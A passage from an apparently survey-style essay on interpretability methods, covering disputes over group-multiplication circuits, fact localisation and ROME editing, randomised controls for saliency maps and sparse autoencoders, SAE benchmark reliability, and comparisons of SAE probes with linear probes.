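Chughtai and colleagues' main network used the standard representation and the "sign" representation, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. The scores predicted from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. They also recovered the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden layer. When they removed the part of that layer corresponding to the standard product, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.8 that random guessing gives. But that product accounted for only 11.3% of the variance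 in the neurons devoted to the standard representation. They also worked out how ReLUs could perform the multiplication only for one-dimensional matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, and noticed that the number a neuron received from each input took only a few distinct values.

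One such neuron might test whether the card that starts in fifth place ends up in first. If the reordering applied first moves this card to place *k*, the neuron receives 2(*k* − 3). If the other reordering brings a card to first place from place *j*, the neuron receives 2(3 − *j*). The total, 2(*k* − *j*), is zero exactly when the two places are the same, meaning the card has moved from fifth to first. The ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed.

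The reorderings that move the card in place *j* to first place form a coset, which is the set produced by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) by one fixed member of the group. The subgroup here consists of the 24 reorderings that leave the first card where it is. There are 25 tests of whether a reordering moves a card from a given starting place to a given finishing place, and together they identify any reordering of five cards.

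Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅, and the larger number of subgroups of S₆, for the one that best fitted each neuron. For over 99.2% of neurons, some subgroup's cosets reduced the variance, usually to less than a millionth of its original value. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

They then went through the earlier evidence point by point. They argued that the outputs match the predicted scores because the network counts the cosets that *ab* and *c* share. In the card example, this count is the number of cards that both put in the same place. It differs from the standard score only by one, so no test of the outputs could separate the two accounts there. Except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers, they found no evidence that the network looks up or multiplies matrices. They also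 found that neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%, compared with −0.2% for neurons that shared only the type of subgroup.

The critics thanked Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

### Interventions that another mechanism also passes

Stander and colleagues became confident in the coset account only after a series of causal interventions gave the results they had predicted. They swapped the numbers learned for the left and right inputs, reversed the signs of one or both, replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, and added noise.

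Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, like hours on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from itself and the identity, so the coset account cannot apply. Accuracy changed in much the same way:

| Intervention | Reorderings of five cards | Addition modulo 53 |
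|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both groups. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that the representation account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explained it without cosets. The ReLU of *t* is (*t* + |*t*|)/2, and in their account the *t*/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons. Using |*t*| therefore roughly doubles the outputs, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

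*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, and that this gives clock arithmetic and reorderings a common template. If this is right, the two kinds of network may respond alike partly because their mechanisms are related, which would make the control weaker than it looks. The interventions still could not confirm the exact coset account.

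### A third account, with a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the standard representation, each card corresponds to one of five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices move these points onto one another. For four cards, the points would be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron uses a pair of points, *b* and *b*′. For inputs *x* and *y* and a candidate answer *z*, it contributes

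−(*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*z*)*b*′) · ReLU(*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀ*ρ*(*y*)*b*′)

where the vector *a* is the same for every neuron in the circuit. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs. When the contributions are added up, the score depends only on *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when *z* = *xy*. The right answer therefore leads the wrong ones by the same margin for every pair of inputs.

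They proved that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup. Each earlier paper had therefore found half of the description of a single neuron. The new account adds how the neurons fit together. It also explains why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues could not explain in the first paper. The other representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

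To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a verifier, a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. This figure must be valid even if the explanation is wrong. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and finds the right answer's smallest lead over any wrong one. It then calculates the largest possible difference between the real network's outputs and the idealised ones. The real network is certain to give the right answer for any input where the lead is larger than this difference.

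Running the network on every input also proves its accuracy without needing an explanation, so an explanation is useful only if it gives a good lower bound on accuracy in less time. On 100 networks trained on S₅, running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and proved 100% accuracy. The new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%, while the coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network.

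The bound averaged 50.4% across the 100 networks, but it was near 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the account, because either *a* varied between neurons or some pairs were missing. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%.

### Why the bound could separate the accounts

An intervention tests one consequence of an explanation, and a different mechanism may have the same consequence. To prove a bound, the verifier has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't specify. Under the coset account, a neuron's total is near zero when the product lies in a certain coset, but the account doesn't specify how large the total is otherwise. It also omits the bias, a constant added to each output, which Wu and colleagues found to be large. They trained further networks without a separate bias and still got no useful bound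 from cosets.

A bound of 0% is weak evidence against an account. Wu and colleagues had to turn their rivals' informal description into a program themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong. Their own account also failed on about half the networks. The comparison shows that their account is complete enough to guarantee the answers of many networks, but it doesn't show that the coset account is false. All the networks they examined had the coset pattern. The coset account is incomplete, however, although Stander and colleagues had written that they "completely reverse engineer" the networks.

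The first account is partly right. The neurons do use irreducible representations, and the trace is a fair higher-level description of the outputs. But in the circuit Wu and colleagues found, the score comes from comparing *ρ*(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹) with a matrix that depends on the learned points and on *a*. The trace is the special case in which this matrix is the identity. The circuit never computes *ρ*(*ab*) and then takes a trace, so the first account appears to be wrong as a literal list of steps. Wu and colleagues are less critical and consider it incomplete because it treats the ReLUs as a black box.

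Later theory supports the parts that survived. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two formalisms, and describes a property of its own construction as essentially equivalent to their main claim. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). They also proved that the neuron's coefficients become rank-one matrices, as Wu and colleagues had observed. The theorem applies to networks that square their totals instead of using ReLUs and are trained on every pair of inputs. It does not imply coset structure, since a rank-one neuron can take a different value on every member of the group.

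Predicting which representations a network will learn is harder. Chughtai and colleagues found that the learned representations varied between networks that differed only in their random starting values. For groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, He and colleagues proved that the representation that dominates a neuron at the start of training almost surely remains dominant. In general, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it.

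### Where a language model stores a fact

Disputes over how language models recall facts have relied on interventions. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the representation of the subject's name, and then restored one clean activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the name's last token (word or piece of a word) recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

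Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject when they process the end of its name, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt. They tested this with ROME, which treats the output matrix *W* of one MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the MLP's average activation for the subject over several short texts. An optimisation finds a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, and ROME then replaces *W* with the matrix *Ŵ* that satisfies

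*Ŵk* = *v*

while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. On 10,000 question-answering records, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

If editing works because it overwrites a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range in which editors usually work. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the rewrite score,

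(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Layer choice explained much less of the variance in many of these experiments (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject.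 The result also held for GPT-2 XL and a second dataset.

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that Meng and colleagues were wrong about where the model carries facts. They suggest that an edit in one layer may override information that has built up in others. Makelov and colleagues later offered the dormant pathway as another explanation. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact, which would make successful edits in many layers unsurprising. If any of these explanations is right, a successful edit to a layer does not confirm that the model stores the fact there.

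Meng and Bau discussed the methods and conclusions with Hase and colleagues before publication. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a different type of language model, cites the finding as another reason to test edits at each location separately.

### Knowledge neurons and the word "knowledge"

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, criticised both ROME and an earlier claim by Dai and colleagues (2022). Dai and colleagues had traced individual facts to two to five "knowledge neurons" in a model's MLPs and found that suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely.

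Niu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that tested whether BERT could match words such as "that" and "those" to a noun. One neuron had high scores for both singular words, "this" and "that", and another for the plurals "these" and "those". Suppressing such neurons shifted the words' probabilities but had limited effect on which word BERT predicted. The search therefore finds "knowledge neurons" for a rule of grammar as readily as for a fact, so it is poor evidence that those neurons hold knowledge of the world. MLPs could still play a part in recalling facts, since they could handle both facts and grammar.

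Niu and colleagues also set two new tests for editing. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should output "Canada" when asked what Rome is the capital of. A model that has learned that a dentist treats toothache should also predict that a dentist treats tooth pain. The editing method ROME failed both tests. They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, and that the original thesis is at best an oversimplification.

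ROME's design would lead us to expect its failure on reversed facts, because the edit changes the value returned for the key "Canada", and a prompt about Rome produces a different key. Meng and colleagues had described MLPs as recalling properties of a subject, which is compatible with associations that run in only one direction. The failure is therefore evidence against calling these associations knowledge, but not against the mechanism Meng and colleagues proposed.

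## What a randomised control shows: saliency maps and sparse autoencoders

Niu and colleagues found that a search for neurons that store facts also identifies neurons for grammar, which made its success with facts less impressive. A randomised control takes this idea further by replacing the learned parts of a network, or of the method that studies it, with random numbers and repeating the analysis. If the results look as good as before, they probably did not depend on what the network or method had learned.

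Critics have used such controls against saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier, and against sparse autoencoders.

### The argument in three premises

1. The randomised network has not learned what the method is supposed to find.
2. The method does about as well on it as on the trained network.
3. A result that is equally likely whether or not a network has learned something is no evidence that it has.

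It follows that the method's good results on the trained network are not evidence of what that network learned. The last premise is a rule of probability:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | learned) / P(result | not learned)

The randomised control estimates the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a method gives a convincing explanation for a random network. Suppose a method gives a convincing explanation for 90 out of 100 trained networks. If it does so for only 5 out of 100 random ones, a convincing explanation multiplies the odds that a network is trained rather than random by 18. If it does so for 90 out of 100 random ones too, a convincing explanation doesn't change the odds.

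Disputes are therefore about the other two premises. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives real images or text, and its architecture still combines them in a particular way, so some of what the method finds may really be there. Whether the method does "about as well" depends on how one measures success.

The conclusion also applies only to the result that was compared. If latents from the trained and randomised networks get the same average score for different reasons, that score can't distinguish the networks, but a closer look at the latents still could.

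### Saliency maps on a network with random weights

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient, which is how fast the classifier's score for a class such as "dog" changes with each pixel. Guided backpropagation alters this calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network, which produces much cleaner maps.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took an image classifier trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random ones, one layer after another, starting at the output. After each step they redrew the saliency maps and compared them with the originals, by eye and with numerical measures of similarity. In another test, they compared maps from a normally trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise its examples.

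Randomising the weights changed the gradient maps, but randomising the upper layers hardly changed the maps from guided backpropagation, even though those layers do much to distinguish one kind of object from another. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that some of these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. An outline of a dog can therefore come from the photograph alone, even if it looks like a good explanation of the answer "dog".

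Defenders of saliency maps objected to the measure of similarity, the choice of tasks and the way the weights were randomised.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) answered an early version of the work in a short note defending integrated gradients, a method they had helped to invent. For each pixel, the method adds up gradients on the way from a baseline image to the real one and multiplies the sum by the pixel's change in brightness. Sundararajan and Taly traced the similarity between maps from trained and random networks to two choices in the analysis. First, the analysis ignored signs. If a trained network gives three pixels the values 3, −2 and 1, and a random one gives them −3, 2 and −1, the maps are opposites, but their absolute values are identical. Second, it included pixels that must score zero because they are the same in the baseline and the image, such as the black background of a white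 digit when the baseline is also black. When they corrected both choices, the maps from trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in the original tests. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a good map of almost any network will highlight it, so the maps for a trained and a randomised network may agree because of the picture rather than because the method ignores the network. They designed simple tasks to separate these causes and concluded that some of the original findings may be artefacts of the tasks.

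Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) objected to randomising layers from the output downwards. This leaves the lower layers trained, and parts of those layers with large activations are still likely to contribute strongly to the output after the layers above become random, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative maps can do very well on the test, because a map of pure noise changes completely every time.

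These objections are a good reason not to rank saliency methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation. If its map stays the same whatever the upper layers compute, the map cannot show what those layers learned, even if it accurately reflects something about the lower ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar findings for probes, sparse autoencoders, the search for circuits and causal abstraction.

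### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they studied. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. One was Pythia as it stood before training. In another, random numbers replaced every weight but kept the mean and variance of the trained weights. The third did the same but left the embeddings alone. (An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token when it enters the model.)

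They also needed a case where the method should fail, so they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each embedding. The word "bridge", for example, became a different list of numbers each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per autoencoder. For each latent, they had a language model write a label in the usual way, from texts that activate the latent. They then gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to the scores for the noise. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations showed broadly the same pattern.

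The comparison with noise helps to explain why. A model with random weights still receives the same list of numbers each time "bridge" occurs. If some trace of that list survives the random layers, an autoencoder can learn a latent for "bridge", and "the word *bridge*" is an accurate description of it. Noise has no such regularity, whereas the random transformers' activations contained a lot of information about the text even though the models had learned nothing.

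Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why the trace should survive. Suppose an activation is *x* = *Dz* + noise, where *z* is a list of concepts of which only a few are present and *D* holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* · noise

This has the same form, with new directions and the same sparse list *z*. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, and the experiments suggest a second cause, which is that the architecture may itself add some of the structure. When the researchers passed plain Gaussian noise through a small random network, the outputs still looked fairly sparse. They don't settle which cause matters more in transformers.

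They also looked for a measure that would separate the models. For each latent, let *p*ₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over the texts that activate it most. The entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise. So the autoencoders had found different things in the two kinds of model, which the interpretability score had missed. But entropy would be a poor score in its place, because it was consistently high for the noise too.

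More abstract latents may even score lower, because a latent for one word is easier to describe than a latent for irony. In the largest model, the trained network's scores seemed to fall in the later layers, where its latents were less tied to single tokens.

### A new title and a narrower claim

The January 2025 version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, questioned how much autoencoders reveal about trained models. The new title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, shifts the criticism from the autoencoders to the metrics used to score them. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues report similar scores for trained and random transformers "in many settings", but add that this does not imply that autoencoders trained on real models fail to learn meaningful features.

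The experiments support the new title much better than they support the old conclusion. The first version already included the entropy result, which showed that the latents differed.

Some of the early response was on Twitter. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a commenter summarised replies by Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers. According to the commenter, they thought the results were valid but partly due to the automated pipeline that wrote and scored the descriptions. Karvonen and Marks helped create SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, so their opinion is worth having. Readers of the paper would learn of it only if they found the thread or the tweets.

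### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder but not the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that the two controls challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. Randomising the language model tests whether the latents reflect what the model learned, while randomising the autoencoder tests whether good scores require a well-trained dictionary.

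An autoencoder has two sets of weights. The encoder determines which texts activate each latent, and the decoder holds the direction that the latent adds to the copied activation. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and never change. Training can adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which a latent becomes active.
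- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They had noticed that after 5% of its training, an ordinary autoencoder already copied activations nearly as well as it ever would, although its directions were still close to their random starting points. The soft-frozen version tests whether such small adjustments are enough.

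Most of the experiments used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK, a common type of autoencoder. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder copies activations, with 1 for a perfect copy. The probing test finds the single latent that best separates two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how often it classifies them correctly. The editing test changes latents to alter a fact in the model's output, for example so that Paris is in Japan. Its result is the average of two scores, one for whether the intended fact changed and one for whether other facts about Paris stayed the same.

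| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability and the fully trained one 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues say in the abstract that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline achieves all three scores, because the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one.

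### What each frozen part can show

The probing and interpretability tests depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The two versions with a restricted decoder put no restriction on what the encoder could learn, so it is not very surprising that their latents were still readable. The frozen encoder is the stricter control for these tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. On probing, it kept 62% of the trained version's advantage over guessing, compared with 87% for the frozen decoder.

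Korznikov and colleagues attribute the randomised control's success at probing to its large number of latents. Nobody trained these latents to respond to anything, but among tens of thousands of them, a few will happen to line up with any given concept, and the test picks the best.

Editing also depends on the decoder, because the changed latents have to write the new fact into the model. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, with no marks for changing the fact and full marks for leaving the others alone. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about a quarter of the trained version's gain over that floor, and the test seems to work quite well here. In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline that matches them has matched a method that hardly works.

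The soft-frozen decoder has the strongest results of the baselines. Korznikov and colleagues made 60 comparisons between fully trained autoencoders and restricted baselines on probing and editing, across two types of autoencoder and three layers. The fully trained version had a statistically significant advantage in 41 of them. They put the share without one at roughly a quarter, but 19 out of 60 is nearly a third. The soft-frozen decoder was significantly worse in only 2 of its 12 comparisons, while the other baselines were significantly worse in 39 out of 48. With three training runs per version, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none.

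How random the soft-frozen directions are is open to question. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a partial match is easy. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start *r* can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

where *u* is any direction at right angles to *r*. Training can choose *u* freely. If a real feature lies at right angles to *r*, the latent's similarity to it can rise from 0 to 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore better described as a partly trained dictionary than as a random one.

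Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which still allows a match of about 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. Evidently, directions can reach these scores without pointing exactly at the model's features. That is enough to support the paper's final conclusion that the current tests cannot certify a dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues add that they are not judging sparse autoencoders as a whole.

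### When the right dictionary is known

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so even a low score for a baseline proves little about the trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of autoencoder with as many latents as there were features, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity above 0.8 with it.

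When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200.

An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning the right dictionary. But TopK scored nearly perfectly, so the task was possible, and the failure of the other types does not show a limit on autoencoders in general. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active, and in this experiment that number was correct. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a different synthetic experiment in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number rose from 20 to 50. Researchers who study a real model do not know the correct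 number. On Gemma, restricted versions of TopK did about as well as the full version, and the same was true of the other types.

### Can the benchmarks rank dictionaries?

Developers use benchmarks to choose between two trained dictionaries, which is harder than telling a trained dictionary from a random one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether six measures from SAEBench are reliable enough for that choice. Chanin helped to create SAEBench, so he is partly criticising his own work.

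He first ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. Two single runs have to differ by about 3.93 standard deviations of these scores for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. For probing with a single latent, this threshold was 0.035. The gap of 0.03 between the frozen decoder and the trained autoencoder would therefore be too small to trust on one run each, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. The threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability and only 0.004 for sae-probes, a newer version of the probing test, probably because sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

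Next, he followed autoencoders through training, on the assumption that a good measure should rise as they improve. Two measures failed:

- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents most important to one classifier, say for the profession "nurse", and checks that classifiers for other professions suffer less.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It then deletes the latents for gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

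When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders. Anyone who trusted these scores would conclude that training makes autoencoders worse.

Chanin also trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined could distinguish differences between the variants from chance variation: four measures of copying, two settings of sae-probes and the combined editing score. On several of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The measures ranked very different autoencoders in moderately similar orders (an average rank correlation of 0.44). For the similar variants the average was 0.08, so their ranking depended almost entirely on the choice of measure.

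The last test used artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the real ones:

| Measure | Setting | Rank correlation with the true match |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 1 latent | 0.70 |
| Probing | 16 latents | 0.49 |
| TPP | 10 latents deleted | −0.03 |
| SCR | 10 latents deleted | 0.65 |
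| SCR | 500 latents deleted | −0.64 |

Even at its better setting, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Probing gave more sensible results, but with 16 latents nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality varied a good deal.

Chanin recommends dropping TPP and SCR. This does not settle the argument over random baselines, which used automated interpretability and editing instead. He could not check those two against known features, because automated interpretability needs real text and editing needs a real language model. He did show that a small gap between a trained and a restricted autoencoder may be due to a flawed metric. The comparison would be worth repeating with sae-probes, which is more reliable.

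The programme of ICML 2026, another of the field's largest conferences, lists both *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and the audit by Chanin. Neither seems to have received a direct published reply.

### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to make such controls routine by turning them into a hypothesis test. The researcher computes a score *T* for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, then repeats the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks. The *p*-value is

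*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this control to probes, using 100 random networks each time. On film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, recognised positive reviews much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers do contain the information, as the paper notes, but much of it was already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing probes only with guessing therefore doesn't separate what the model's layers computed from what was already in the embeddings.

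What a randomised control tests therefore depends on which parts of the network are randomised. In a third experiment, researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. To find out what the layers had added, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone gave an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The last layers of the trained model gave clearly better predictions than the random ones, which is evidence that they had learned something about geography. If the researchers had also randomised the embeddings, the difference between the trained and random models would have included the embeddings' contribution as well as the layers'. Other possible controls include shuffling the labels, rotating the activations at random or using a checkpoint from early in training.

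The paper slightly overstates the protection when it says that no such artefacts can remain after full randomisation. At a threshold of 0.05, up to one random network in 20 will still pass, and testing many layers makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction for BERT's 12 layers would require a *p*-value of about 0.004, and so at least 239 random networks. That many controls is practical for probes but not for sparse autoencoders, at least on an academic budget. Each autoencoder in the study by Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so even 20 controls for one layer would take ten days.

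Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but not that it is the right explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny system that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either one leaves the output correct, so a researcher could report that the system works through A, through B, or through both. Comparing the system with a random network cannot distinguish these explanations, because all three fit its normal behaviour perfectly, but intervening on the components can. If the input is 0, setting either A or B to 1 by hand changes the output to 1, which only the explanation with both components predicts.

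## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

A trained sparse autoencoder can beat the random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues used and still be the wrong tool for a task. To find out whether it is useful, researchers have to compare it with the simplest method that does the same task. For reading a known property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful, that method is a linear probe.

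### What makes a baseline fair

A simpler method is a fair baseline if it gets the same data (here, the same labelled examples), the same access to the model and the same tuning effort as the new one. An autoencoder has already been trained on a large amount of unlabelled text, and the studies below do not remove this advantage. Access matters because a classifier that uses the activations at every word of a text may beat one that uses only those at the last word simply because it has more information.

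A method can win by chance if it is tuned more than its rival. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a new method and one version of the old method, and reports the best test score for each. If all eleven versions are equally good and their scores vary independently, the new method has a 10 in 11 chance of scoring higher. Researchers usually guard against this by choosing the version on separate validation data and using the test data only for the final score.

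### A classifier made from latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of classifier on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including recognising front-page headlines, finding the phrase "living room" in a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Google's Gemma-2-9B and saved the activation *x* at the last token in layer 20.

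A linear probe uses *x* as it is. To build a probe from latents, the researchers passed *x* through an autoencoder to get the long list *z*, then calculated for each latent *i*

|mean of *z*ᵢ over positive examples − mean of *z*ᵢ over negative examples|

They kept the *k* latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and learned weights only for those. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and each had between about 16,000 and a million latents.

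The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. At recognising basketball players' names, a single latent for basketball teams and players scored 0.943, and a linear probe on the raw activations scored 0.995.

An autoencoder computes every latent from *x*, so a probe on latents has no information that the raw activations lack. Such a probe could still do better when training examples are few or misleading. A linear probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and may fit accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe limited to 16 meaningful latents has fewer ways to do this. Kantamneni and colleagues chose difficult conditions where this advantage should appear.

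### 113 datasets and four difficult conditions

The researchers imagined a practitioner who already has five methods for raw activations: logistic regression (the linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network. The practitioner tries all five, picks the one with the best validation score and uses it on the test data. The researchers then added the latent probes to the five methods, repeated the choice and measured how much the test score changed, rather than simply comparing the classifiers' scores. They called this the "quiver of arrows".

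The change can be negative. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, and a latent probe scores 0.91 on validation data but 0.88 on test data, the practitioner will pick the latent probe and lose 0.02.

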